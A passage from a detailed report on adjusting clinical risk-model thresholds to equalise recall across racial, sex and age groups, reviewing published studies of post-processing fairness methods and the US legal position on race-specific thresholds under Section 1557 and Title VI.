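| Staying 180 days, Hispanic and non-Hispanic, trees | 11.0 | 0.3 | 10.8 | 98% | −3.0 |
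| Staying 180 days, three age groups, trees | 45.0 | 0.5 | 44.4 | 99% | −4.4 |
| Opioid use disorder, men and women, weaker network | 22.5 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 98% | −40 |
| Opioid use disorder, men and women, stronger network | 20.6 | 2.9 | 17.7 | 86% | about −2 |
| Opioid use disorder, Black and white, stronger network | 46.0 | 3.4 | 42.5 | 92% | about −7 |

Gaps and changes are in percentage points, and small discrepancies are due to rounding. The treatment study's figures are averages over ten runs, so they slightly understate the remaining gaps, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. In a typical single run, the gap with the tree model was between 0.6 and 1.2 points.

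The adjustments remove a large share of the gap in nearly every row, but the change in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to 40 points. Removing 98% of a gap is therefore very weak evidence that an adjustment was a good idea.

### Why accuracy fell in one task and not the other

The same method, applied to the same patients, barely reduced accuracy in predicting dropout but lowered it by three to four points in predicting stays beyond 180 days. The larger loss came mainly from raising recall for both groups rather than from equalising it. Before the adjustment, the tree model identified 29% of the white patients and 53% of the Black patients who stayed that long. Afterwards it identified about 62% in both groups.

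Recall ended at about 62%, as did the share of correct predictions among patients who left earlier. This would be expected if the software had optimised for balanced accuracy. Among white patients, balanced accuracy rose from about 59% to 62%, while ordinary accuracy fell.

The study also tested exponentiated gradient reduction, which builds the fairness rule into training. It brought recall to about 33% in both racial groups. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, from 65.9% for the original model to 65.7%, but recall for Black patients fell by 20 points. Most of the 3.2 points of accuracy lost with Threshold Optimizer therefore came from identifying many more of the patients who stayed, rather than from equalising recall.

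About 61% of patients left within 180 days, so predicting this for every patient would have been correct about 61% of the time. After the adjustment for age, the tree model was no more accurate than this, and logistic regression was less accurate, at 57%.

### Comparing adjustments for depression

For depression, Dang and colleagues compared five methods, two of which adjust a model's output. One was their own population-sensitivity rule, which lowers the threshold only for groups with below-average recall. The other was calibrated equalised odds. They tried every method on 32 combinations of dataset, model type and patient characteristic, and rated each result with a single score:

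1.25 × balanced accuracy × (1 − gap) / (0.25 × balanced accuracy + 1 − gap)

The population-sensitivity rule came first in 18 of the 32 comparisons, and reweighing the training data came first in 12. Calibrated equalised odds came first in only one and usually reduced balanced accuracy. This is respectable evidence for the population-sensitivity rule, although its inventors ran the comparisons and chose the metric.

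The score gives more weight to performance than to fairness, but it can still improve when performance drops noticeably. In NHANES, closing the 16.7-point gap between women and men would improve the score as long as balanced accuracy fell by less than about 2.5 points, a loss that a clinic might or might not accept. Dang and colleagues also treated any gap of up to 10 points as fair. Before any adjustment, the gap between the sexes in UK Biobank was just over that limit.

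The score-adjustment rule reportedly narrowed recall gaps in general without reducing balanced accuracy much, but it produced more false positives in the group with low recall. Reweighing also reduced false positives in the group with high recall, which may suit a service with little spare capacity. Reweighing was the best method for income in NHANES, where it cut the gap from 24.9 points to 9.3.

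The exception was the LONGSCAN dataset, where every method the researchers applied to sex considerably reduced balanced accuracy. They attribute this to the small number of participants. Sex was also the most important predictor in the model, so a method that evens out results between the sexes has to counteract much of what the model had learned.

### Separate thresholds that lowered recall

Separate thresholds do not always help to equalise recall. *Predictive Models for Low Birth Weight* (Brown et al., 2025) used birth certificates and insurance claims for 191,943 births in Arkansas to predict which babies would weigh less than 2,500 grams. With a shared threshold, recall was 82.4% for Black mothers and 61.0% for white mothers. Accuracy for Black mothers was 50.8%, so a developer who looked at accuracy would have concluded that the model performed poorly for them.

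The researchers then set a threshold for each racial group by maximising Youden's J, a common summary of a test's performance:

J = recall − false positive rate

Accuracy for Black mothers rose to 73.5%, but recall fell to 56.5%, below white mothers' initial recall. Under the new thresholds, the model flagged Black mothers only at a higher predicted risk than white mothers.

This follows from the definition of J as recall minus the false positive rate. If a share p of a group has the condition, flagging one more patient with risk r raises expected recall in proportion to r / p and the expected false positive rate in proportion to (1 − r) / (1 − p). The increase in recall is larger only when r is greater than p. If scores are calibrated, J is therefore highest when the threshold equals the group's prevalence.

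Low birth weight affected 14.3% of Black births and 7.3% of white births in the test data. Maximising J in each group therefore means flagging Black mothers whose risk is above about 14% and white mothers whose risk is above about 7%. This treats a found case as worth six false alarms among Black mothers and nearly 13 among white mothers, values that a committee seems unlikely to choose deliberately.

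Prevalence and the published results allow a rough estimate of the effect. In 1,000 Black births, about 143 babies would have low birth weight. The original model would find 118 of them and raise about 470 false alarms. With the new threshold, it would find 81 and raise about 200. The hospital would avoid roughly seven false alarms for each additional case it missed.

Brown and colleagues were considering services such as group prenatal care and visits from community health workers, where a false alarm does little harm but a missed case may do a lot. They therefore advised against all the alternatives they tested, even though these raised accuracy for Black mothers. Their advice seems right for a service with room for everyone the model flags. If places were scarce, the 270 avoided false alarms would matter more, because each would free a place for someone else.

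Lowering the threshold for white mothers instead would have equalised recall without removing flags from Black mothers. It would have found more low-weight babies in white families but also raised more false alarms there. It would not have helped Black mothers, who were twice as likely to need the service.

### Sample size and fresh data

Wang and colleagues chose thresholds on one part of their data and tested them on another, which included about 10,400 courses of treatment in which a Black patient dropped out. With a sample that large, the sampling error in recall is only about one percentage point either way. They report standard deviations over ten random splits rather than confidence intervals. Because each record is a course of treatment rather than a person, the same patient could appear in both the training and the test data.

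Testing on patients from the same years is also easier than testing on later ones. When Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis on records from 2020 to 2023 with newly trained models, the difference in error rates between Black and white patients was much smaller before any adjustment. For the tree model, the larger of the gaps in recall and false positive rate was 15 points, compared with 27 in the earlier analysis. A correction sized for the earlier years could have been too large for the later ones.

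Dang and colleagues learned their thresholds from training data and tested them on the remaining participants, rotating the split so that each participant was in the test set once. They report 95% intervals for recall in each group. Brown and colleagues set thresholds on 70% of births, tested them on the other 30% and compared groups using 95% intervals.

Yaseliani and colleagues split their data into a training set and a test set but do not say which one they used to choose the threshold. If they used the test set, recall is nearly equal partly because the threshold was chosen on the same data. Sampling error is a more serious problem. With only 14 men and 27 women, the stronger network's original gap of 20.6 points has a margin of error of about 30 points, so there may have been no real gap between men and women.

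The comparison by race uses even fewer cases, as the test set included only three Black people with opioid use disorder. The stronger network found one of them before the threshold was adjusted and all three afterwards, which accounts for most of the 42.5-point reduction in the gap. When the researchers retrained the network on cases matched with similar people who did not have the disorder, it found none of the three at the default threshold.

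Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, tried to recognise mental health conditions from people's faces, voices, words and heart rates during remote interviews by video call. Their dataset of 73 participants, 51 with a condition and 22 without, is too small to settle much. They used Fairlearn to set a threshold for each group, aiming for equalised odds, and tested the thresholds on held-out participants.

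The adjustment improved the fairness measures but lowered F1, which combines recall and precision. Jiang and colleagues consider this trade-off reasonable. Their main measure of equalised odds is the smaller of two ratios: the lowest group recall divided by the highest, and the lowest group false positive rate divided by the highest. A value of 1 means that recall and false positive rate are both equal across groups.

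This ratio can change sharply when a group has few people. If the 22 participants without a condition were 11 men and 11 women, and the system wrongly flagged two men and four women, the ratio of false positive rates would be 0.5. Wrongly flagging one more man would raise it to 0.75, so an extra mistake would make the system look fairer. The researchers repeated their test 100 times with different splits, which reduces the effect of chance in any single split but doesn't increase the number of participants.

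### Groups outside the adjustment

Adjusting scores by race can also change results by age or sex, but only some of the studies checked for this. Dang and colleagues found that correcting one gap did not generally widen others, but it did so often enough to worry them. The two methods that adjust the output caused less widening than removing the sensitive characteristic from the training data. Correcting one gap was more likely to widen another when the two characteristics were negatively correlated.

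Wang and colleagues used the tree model to examine groups defined by race and age, and by race and ethnicity. On average, false positive rates fell and became more similar across these smaller groups. They did not report how recall changed in these groups, so older Black patients who dropped out may, for instance, have lost more flags than younger ones.

In the Arkansas study, the researchers used separate thresholds to help groups with low accuracy, but this reduced accuracy for Hispanic mothers. In the first version of the model, recall was 49% for Hispanic mothers and 58% for white mothers. The researchers tried separate thresholds with three models, and recall for Hispanic mothers rose significantly with only one, which did not use race to predict risk.

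These studies excluded the smallest groups from their comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared only Black and white patients because the other racial groups were small. Brown and colleagues left out about 9,200 births to Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American mothers and mothers of unknown race when they tested the alternatives, although the first model was less accurate for all these groups than for white mothers. Jiang and colleagues excluded two Hispanic participants and four of other races from the analysis by race, and two non-binary participants from the analysis by gender. A hospital that serves many such patients can't assume that the published reductions apply to them.

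## Results across many datasets and studies

Two recent comparisons each tested several adjustments on several health datasets, but they disagree about which works best. The reviews of published studies mostly cover other remedies. None of this work fairly tests the simplest method, which is to set a separate threshold for each group that produces the chosen recall.

### Seven adjustments on eight datasets

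In 2025, Dang and colleagues compared only methods that adjust a trained model's output, so their study is the most relevant to a hospital that can't retrain. They applied seven methods to logistic regression, boosted decision trees and neural networks. Of their eight datasets, four were medical (diabetes, heart disease, depression and medical spending) and four were standard fairness benchmarks (income, credit, bank marketing and criminal records). Most datasets recorded more than one characteristic, such as sex and age, which gave 17 combinations of dataset and characteristic, 10 of them medical.

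The researchers measured performance by balanced accuracy and F1. They measured fairness by the recall gap, and by the average of the recall gap and the gap in false positive rates.

### The Fairea baseline

Making a model's predictions worse can shrink the gap between groups. Fairea, a test that software engineers published in 2021, uses this to set a minimum standard for methods that reduce the gap. The analyst replaces the model's decisions with the same answer for a growing random share of people and records how the gap and the performance fall together. A method is worth using only if it achieves a better trade-off between the two than this random replacement does.

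In the invented cohort, balanced accuracy is 81.0% and the recall gap is 20 points. If the hospital left a random half of its patients unflagged, whatever the model had decided, recall would fall to 40% in group A and 30% in group B. The gap would halve to 10 points, but balanced accuracy would fall to 65.5%. If the hospital left every patient unflagged, the gap would be zero and balanced accuracy would be 50%. An adjustment that halves the gap therefore has to keep balanced accuracy above 65.5% to do better than unflagging patients at random.

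Dang and colleagues sorted results into five regions:

| Region | Gap | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Smaller | Better |
| Good trade-off | Smaller | Worse, but above the baseline |
| Poor trade-off | Smaller | Below the baseline |
| Inverted trade-off | Larger | Better |
| Lose-lose | Larger | Worse |

For medical data, they added a stricter threshold of 90% of the original performance, and they suggest that some high-stakes uses may need one closer to 99%.

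Passing the Fairea test is still weak evidence that an adjustment is good for patients. The baseline can rule out a bad method, but it can't detect levelling down. Lowering B's threshold to 0.12 raises balanced accuracy to 81.8%, so it counts as a win-win, although net benefit falls. Raising A's threshold to 0.35 misses 160 more cases and helps nobody in B, yet its balanced accuracy of 75.4% counts as a good trade-off and clears the 90% line. F1 is even slightly higher when A's threshold is raised than when B's is lowered (49.6% against 48.8%).

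### Results by method

These are the average effects across all the real datasets and types of model:

| Method | Recall gap | Average gap in recall and false positive rate | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option | Much smaller | Smaller | Almost unchanged |
| Population-sensitivity rule | Much smaller | Somewhat smaller | Almost unchanged |
| GSTAR | Much smaller | Much smaller | Worse |
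| Equalised odds | Much smaller | Much smaller | Worse |
| Multiaccuracy Boost | Somewhat smaller | Much smaller | Much worse |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Unchanged | Larger | Somewhat worse |
| FACT | Larger | Larger | Much worse |

Dang and colleagues consider the reject option and the population-sensitivity rule the most balanced methods. The ranking was similar for all three model types, although boosted trees had smaller gaps to begin with and so gained less. The methods generally reduced performance more on the medical datasets, where the outcome tended to be rarer. GSTAR, however, did better on the medical datasets than on the others.

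The comparison was not quite even. Several of the researchers who ran it had also invented the population-sensitivity rule. They set the reject option to search for a small recall gap but ran GSTAR on its default setting, which targets equalised odds. A method that targets recall is likely to do well when methods are judged on recall.

The equalised odds result also needs care, because readers could mistake it for a test of group thresholds. The researchers used the version in IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, which randomly changes yes-or-no decisions without using the underlying scores. In the invented cohort, closing the gap this way caused 810 extra false alarms, compared with 216 for a lower threshold. This version would be expected to reduce performance, and thresholds fitted to the scores might have done considerably better.

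The reported averages also leave out recall in each group, so they show that the reject option narrowed the gap but not whether it raised recall in one group or lowered it in the other. It probably did both, because it moves the two groups' thresholds in opposite directions.

### Overlapping scores and small groups

Dang and colleagues also generated artificial patients to vary one feature of the data at a time. Each patient had two measurements, and the sign of the first determined the patient's group. They report that about 20% of one group and 75% of the other had the condition. Even a well-made model would be expected to show a recall gap when prevalence differs that much.

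They then moved the typical measurements of sick and healthy patients closer together or further apart. The more the measurements overlapped, the larger the unadjusted model's gaps were. The population-sensitivity rule and the reject option did best when there was a lot of overlap, and GSTAR did best when there was little. Many clinical models separate patients only modestly (the best opioid-treatment model had an AUROC of 0.69), so a hospital is more likely to face a lot of overlap.

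In another test, the researchers varied the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 10% to 90% and kept the test patients the same. Across that range, the population-sensitivity rule and the reject option continued to work well, while FACT, Multiaccuracy Boost and calibrated equalised odds did badly.

On real medical data with a very uneven outcome and a small disadvantaged group, by contrast, equalised odds and calibrated equalised odds most often passed both the Fairea baseline and the 90% line. Dang and colleagues therefore suggest calibrated equalised odds for such cases. But only two of the 17 combinations, age and race in the UK Biobank depression data, fit that description. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the group's earlier depression study, where calibrated equalised odds came first in only one of 32 comparisons. One dataset seems too little evidence to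 justify a method that can withhold the model's prediction from randomly chosen patients.

### Side effects on other characteristics

Using logistic regression on all their datasets, Dang and colleagues also checked how often adjusting for one characteristic, such as sex, changed the gap for another. The reject option widened the recall gap for some other characteristic in 11% of cases, and GSTAR did so in 10%. With false positives included, the reject option widened the average gap in 36% of cases, and the population-sensitivity rule did so in 18%. The two recommended methods were therefore the most likely to widen gaps for other characteristics.

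Large harms were more common in the medical datasets. The researchers attribute this to negative correlations between characteristics, which were also more common there. For example, if most patients in the age group with lower recall belong to the sex with higher recall, extra flags for that age group would go mainly to the sex that already had higher recall. The link between negative correlation and harm was fairly strong for the population-sensitivity rule (correlation −0.71), but weaker for the reject option and GSTAR, where chance could explain it.

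FACT and Multiaccuracy Boost often narrowed the gaps for other characteristics, but both also made the predictions much worse, and a model that predicts badly for everyone can have small gaps.

### The FAIR-CARE comparison

In *FAIR-CARE*, Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026) tested 12 methods on seven health datasets and six types of model. Four of the methods were post-processing: equalised odds, calibrated equalised odds, the reject option and Threshold Optimizer. Equalised odds performed best of these four on nearly all the data, whereas a different method came first in the 2025 comparison.

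Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Criscuolo and colleagues ranked methods by how many of 11 fairness criteria they met, only one of which was equal recall. On equal recall alone, calibrated equalised odds did best on the partly balanced datasets. On the skewed ones, either the reject option or equalised odds did best, depending on how the researchers measured the difference in recall. Most of these advantages were not statistically significant.

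The definition of "fair" was also lenient. A model passed if recall differed between groups by less than 15 percentage points, so a model with 80% recall in one group and 66% in the other counted as fair. The researchers also used a second test, which fails a model when one group's miss rate is more than about 35% higher than the other's. The model in this example would fail that test, because its miss rates are 20% and 34%. A hospital would probably prefer the second test.

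One detailed example concerns 1,818 patients in an AIDS treatment trial from the 1990s, of whom about 23% died. The researchers applied equalised odds by race to a model that predicts death:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, of 11 | 5 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 88.6% | 84.4% |
| Recall | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| Precision | 78.3% | 68.2% |

Criscuolo and colleagues describe the effect on performance as minimal. But an 8-point fall in recall would mean missing about 33 more of roughly 420 deaths. Moving a threshold usually raises either recall or precision at the expense of the other. Here both fell, which again fits a method that changes decisions at random. (The researchers used the same IBM toolkit.)

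Threshold Optimizer was probably at a disadvantage. The researchers kept default settings wherever they could, and by default this tool equalises the share of each group that the model flags. If they left that setting alone, its middling rank doesn't show how well it can equalise recall.

Some of the datasets were very small. After cleaning, the sepsis data had 878 patients, about 35 of whom died. Splitting these patients by sex and then into test samples left so few in some groups that the equalised odds software produced a division-by-zero error, and the researchers had to use fewer, larger samples. The reject option, by contrast, failed on the largest dataset until they cut the data to 5,000 records and five variables.

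Results on the largest dataset, from 130 American hospitals, also show that a weak model can easily appear fair. The best accuracy was 61.6%, while giving every patient the more common answer would have scored about 57%. Yet the models met between 9 and 11 of the 11 criteria before any adjustment, which Criscuolo and colleagues take as a sign that good performance and fairness can go together.

### A fairness gain that did not carry over

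Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, used records from the same 130 hospitals and found large differences between racial groups. They predicted readmission within 30 days, which happened in 11% of cases, and compared several racial groups instead of two. So the same records can look fair or unfair depending on how the analyst defines the outcome and the groups.

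The researchers planned a pipeline to deal with several sources of bias in turn, such as missing data, unrepresentative samples and changes over time, but they could test only part of it. They gave the model information about which data were missing, and they weighted patients so that the racial mix matched a target population. Both steps need retraining, so the results are not evidence about post-processing. They are still a useful warning about results from a single dataset, because the researchers repeated the test on synthetic records that imitate claims to Medicare, the American public insurance for older people.

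| | Hospital records, ordinary model | Hospital records, modified model | Synthetic claims, ordinary model | Synthetic claims, modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in share flagged | 20.6 points | 12.4 points | 69.3 points | 73.0 points |
| Lowest group recall divided by highest | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| AUROC | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Mean squared error | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.183 |

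In the hospital records, the modified model flagged patients from different racial groups at more similar rates, which was the researchers' main measure of fairness. In the synthetic claims, the same changes slightly widened the gap in flagging rates. Measured recall became less equal across groups in both datasets. In the hospital records, the ratio of the lowest group's recall to the highest group's fell from 44% to 29%. The intervals are wide (22% to 69% before, 10% to 55% after), so recall may not have become less equal, but there is no sign that it became more equal. The researchers used a third source, an American health survey, only to check data quality.

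The lower error is still high. Giving every patient the average risk of 11% would produce a mean squared error of about 0.10, less than half that of either model on the hospital records. Both models were trained with extra weight on the rare outcome, which tends to push scores far above the real risks. A hospital with scores like these should recalibrate them before considering any other change.

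An earlier version of the paper reported that the pipeline improved both fairness and ranking. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An could not reproduce this when they reran the analysis from the raw data, so they withdrew the claim. Few studies of fairness methods are checked this way, and some of the others might not reproduce either.

### Counting successes in published studies

Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. They chose that date to exclude work on the large language models that followed ChatGPT, so even the newest studies were over three years old when the review was published. Twenty-eight of the studies covered racial or ethnic bias. All 35 analysed existing records, and none tested a remedy in a real clinical setting.

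Of the eight studies in the review that used post-processing, seven recalibrated the scores and one used calibrated equalised odds. The review therefore offers almost no evidence about group thresholds.

Researchers reported that their remedy worked in 30 of the 35 studies (86%). Gadhoumi and colleagues stress that this figure reflects the researchers' conclusions about their own work. The studies shared no definition of success or threshold for it, and none reported asking patients or clinicians how large a reduction would matter. In the heart-risk experiment described earlier, recalibration made the scores more accurate at the 7.5% threshold but made the share of missed cases less equal across groups. Researchers could report that result as a success or a failure, depending on the measure they chose.

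Other reviews also found that studies used different kinds of models and measures. The studies listed in *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* include two image classifiers judged by accuracy, a model of deaths in intensive care judged by the gap in missed cases, and a spending model judged by five measures. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* found only seven studies that tried to correct an existing model or dataset.

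Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023) conducted a broader review for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health and Healthcare*. They searched 11,500 records and included 58 studies, 44 of which tested a remedy. They sorted the remedies into eight types. Five change an algorithm's inputs or the outcome it predicts, for example by removing race or replacing it with a biological measurement, so a hospital that receives only scores cannot use those five.

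Tipton and colleagues also examined how 18 algorithms affect racial disparities in care. In the 17 studies they found, four algorithms reduced disparities, 13 maintained or worsened them, and one made no difference. They rated the risk of bias as moderate in 12 of these studies and high in five.

### Conflicting accounts of the opioid study

Reviews can also misreport the studies they count. Gadhoumi and colleagues list three studies as having ineffective remedies. One is the opioid misuse study described earlier, *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021), but Thompson and colleagues reported there that recalibration removed the gap in missed cases between Black and white patients, which would ordinarily count as a success.

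A third paper, *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, describes race-specific thresholds followed by recalibration, and concludes that these "only partially reduced inequities" in referrals for treatment and education. Such inequities could remain even if the gap in missed cases disappeared, since identifying a patient does not guarantee a referral. Thompson and colleagues compared a different outcome, miss rates.

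The classification of the opioid study matters because there are so few studies. If it counts as a success, only one of the eight post-processing studies failed, and that one had also treated patient groups separately when building the model. The original listing counts it as ineffective, so two of the three ineffective remedies involved post-processing. That could easily make post-processing seem less reliable than changing the training data or the training itself, since every study that did so reported success.

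Reviews also seem to disagree about the care-programme study by Obermeyer and colleagues. Gadhoumi and colleagues list it as one of the two studies with no observable effect. The primary care review describes what appears to be the same study, but reports that predicting illness instead of cost significantly raised the share of Black patients who could get extra help. A hospital that wants to rely on a particular result should read the original study.

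### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all these studies use old records of patients whose outcomes are known. The analyst changes the decisions on paper and counts the errors. This is a sensible first step that tests both versions of a model on the same patients, but it can't show whether nurses would act on the extra flags, or start ignoring all flags because more were false. Tipton and colleagues make the same point about modelling studies in general, which have to assume that staff use an algorithm as intended.

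Studies often reuse the same public benchmarks. Data collected from 130 hospitals between 1999 and 2008 appear in the FAIR-CARE comparison, the pipeline study and a widely used set of diabetes examples for fairness software. UK Biobank supplied the depression data for the 2025 comparison, one of the four populations in the earlier depression study, and participants for the 2018 test of Multiaccuracy Boost. Agreement between studies that share data is weaker evidence than agreement between separate hospitals. Some benchmarks are also too old to resemble current practice. One of the seven FAIR-CARE datasets first appeared in a 1988 publication.

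Researchers usually choose their own measure of success and sometimes test a method they invented. Neither practice is dishonest, but both make a favourable result more likely. Journals may add to the problem, as Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect that studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. A success rate of 86% does look too high for a field with no agreed standard. The true rate could be much lower, but nobody can estimate it from the published studies alone.

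Neither comparison seems to have tested group thresholds set to equalise recall, which is the result a hospital most needs. In one, the closest method was the population-sensitivity rule, which brings groups up to the average without making them equal. In the other, it was Threshold Optimizer, probably set to equalise something else. The best support for plain group thresholds comes from the large opioid-treatment study, which aimed for equalised odds, and from Cruz and Hardt's tests on survey data. Running the missing comparison on existing hospital records would take few resources.

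Evidence about patients' health can be collected, though it would take longer. Tipton and colleagues describe a study of the score that American hospitals began using in 2005 to decide who gets a lung transplant. Before then, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of white patients died or became too ill for surgery within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. Other changes in care may explain part of the improvement, and the score was a new way of allocating lungs, not an adjustment to an existing score. Neither of the two comparisons, nor any of the 35 studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed, followed patients this way after a hospital changed its thresholds.

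## The law on using race, sex or age in a threshold

A hospital can face discrimination complaints whether it uses one threshold for all patients or a different one for each group. Suppose that groups A and B are racial groups. If the tool misses 40% of sick patients in B and 20% in A under a single threshold, patients in B can complain of disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than another. If the hospital responds by flagging patients in B at 0.12 and patients in A at 0.20, a patient in A who scores 0.15 can complain of disparate treatment, because the hospital would have flagged her if she had belonged to the other race. In 2025 and 2026, US agencies withdrew rules against disparate impact by race and became stricter about disparate treatment. Under European law, developers are expected to correct biased models, but the law also restricts the data they need to do it.

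### Section 1557 and its decision-tool rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the detailed rules, published in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). They apply to hospitals, clinics, doctors' practices, nursing homes and health insurers that get HHS funding directly or indirectly, and to software companies only if they get such funding too.

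One of these rules, 45 CFR 92.210, concerns "patient care decision support tools". The term includes anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to an AI model. The rule has three parts:

- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs or factors measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
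- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Under this wording, a model that doesn't use race, sex or age falls outside the second and third parts even if it misses twice as many cases in Black patients, although the general ban still applies. If the hospital then sets thresholds by race, race almost certainly becomes a factor in the tool, and all three parts apply.

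### What counts as a reasonable effort

The civil rights office of HHS, known as OCR, explained in 2024 how it would judge a hospital's efforts to identify these tools. It may consider:

- the hospital's size and resources
- whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or customised it
- whether the developer warned of possible discrimination, or the hospital knew that the inputs included a protected trait
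- whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools.

A hospital that changes a threshold has customised the tool, so it should expect closer scrutiny than one that uses the tool as supplied. If it has reason to think that a tool uses race or could discriminate, it should check public sources or ask the developer. It doesn't have to obtain the developer's training data or find every input that measures race indirectly. Federal rules have required developers of certified records systems to disclose the use of inputs such as race, but HHS proposed in December 2025 to drop much of that duty. A hospital should therefore ask for this information in its contract with the developer.

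OCR chose not to prescribe specific steps for reducing the risk. Its main example is an old formula for kidney function that adjusted the result for Black patients, so their kidneys had to be in worse condition before they qualified for the same care. A hospital could switch to the newer formula, which does not use race. OCR also encouraged written policies, staff training and monitoring.

Cary, Zink and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms*, reviewed 109 articles for ways to meet HHS's proposed rule and found no agreement on a single best practice. The final rule sets no maximum recall gap and doesn't require equal recall.

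### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The decision-tool rule is still in force. Its general ban took effect in July 2024, and hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply with its other two parts. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider 2024 rules that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination, but not the decision-tool rule. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rest of the 2024 rules remain in force.

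It is less clear whether HHS intends to enforce the decision-tool rule. Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that new policy priorities, the removal of online compliance resources and a reorganisation had made the department's intentions harder to judge. No enforcement action under the rule appears to be public. Hospitals still face legal risk, because a later administration could enforce the same text and patients can bring their own lawsuits under Section 1557.

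A more important change came through Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. In July 2026 HHS removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, which the Section 1557 rules incorporate. The Department of Justice (2025) had already done the same with its own Title VI rules. The director of OCR said that HHS would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

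LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* lists the provisions HHS deleted. One banned methods that have the effect of discriminating by race. Another allowed an organisation to give special consideration to race to reach groups it was not serving adequately, which would have helped support a lower threshold in group B.

The National Health Law Program objected that the Justice Department's change leaves a gap in enforcement and makes discriminatory effects in health care harder to identify, prevent and remedy. The pressure to act on a recall gap has weakened but not disappeared, because HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it decides whether discrimination was intentional. A hospital that documents a large gap, learns its cause and does nothing could have trouble explaining why.

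### Are race-specific thresholds lawful?

No American court or agency appears to have ruled on thresholds that differ by race in order to equalise recall. The closest dispute concerned scarce COVID-19 treatments. In late 2021 New York's health department told doctors to count being non-white or Hispanic as a risk factor when deciding who should get the treatments. Two federal lawsuits failed in 2022 because the plaintiffs could not show that the guidance had harmed them, so the courts never decided whether it was lawful. When the Supreme Court declined to hear one of the cases in 2023, Justice Alito wrote that any new attempt to ration treatment by race would deserve prompt review.

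A hospital could most easily defend separate thresholds if the model's scores understated risk in group B, because separate thresholds would then flag patients in both groups at the same actual risk. Under a shared threshold, patients in B would need a higher actual risk than patients in A to be flagged, much as the old kidney formula delayed care for Black patients.

The hospital could also cite OCR's 2024 explanation that hospitals may use tools that address health disparities, and the Section 1557 rules, which allow voluntary steps to overcome conditions that have limited a group's participation. But neither permission covers steps that are themselves discriminatory, so neither settles whether the hospital may use race, sex or age in a threshold.

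The hospital could also argue that no patient loses from separate thresholds. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, partly because a place given to one applicant is denied to another. If the hospital leaves A's threshold at 0.20 and has enough staff to handle the 256 extra flags in B, no patient in A loses a flag. This defence fails if flagged patients compete for a fixed number of places.

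The case against race-specific thresholds is that a hospital may flag one patient and not another with the same score because of their race. Under the approach that the Supreme Court applied to admissions, an organisation that classifies people by race must show that it has a compelling reason and that no race-neutral method would work. Equalising recall is unlikely to count as a compelling reason. HHS now explicitly objects to "racial balancing", and a threshold set to equalise recall across races could easily be described that way. In September, HHS (2026) found that admissions at Duke's medical school violated both Title VI and Section 1557. That case did not involve a clinical tool, but it shows that HHS will use Section 1557 against the use of race in selection.

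The hospital would also struggle to show that it had no alternative, because it could lower the threshold for everyone, collect better data on patients with sparse records, or correct the scores using clinical measurements. These steps are much safer legally, even when the hospital takes them because it is worried about a racial gap. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions rules, although the school board had wanted a more diverse intake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

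A race-specific threshold used only to equalise recall would probably fail a serious challenge in the United States in late 2026. One that corrects a proven error in the scores has better prospects, though the outcome is uncertain. A threshold that makes care harder to get for a disadvantaged group has the worst prospects. The thresholds in *Predictive Models for Low Birth Weight* required a higher predicted risk from Black mothers than from white mothers, which is very close to what OCR criticised in the kidney formula.

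### Sex and age

Doctors already use different limits for men and women in some tests, such as the haemoglobin level that defines anaemia. A different threshold for women is therefore easier to defend than one for Black patients, if it rests on a clinical difference. The Section 1557 rules ban treating people differently by sex when this causes more than minimal harm, but they let a hospital withhold a service that it reasonably judges inappropriate for a particular patient. A hospital that lowers the threshold for women should be able to give a clinical reason, for instance that the disease presents differently in women and the model underestimates their risk, because a recall gap alone is a weaker justification.

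Age is the easiest of the three to justify using. OCR called race "highly suspect" as an input but said that age is more likely to have a clinical, evidence-based purpose. A hospital may be able to meet its duty to reduce risk by showing that age is clinically relevant to the tool. The Age Discrimination Act also allows distinctions that reasonably take age into account where this is necessary to a programme's normal operation.

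The ban also covers combinations of traits. The clinical case for using age would be a weak defence of a threshold for Black women over 70, because the threshold would still treat patients differently by race.

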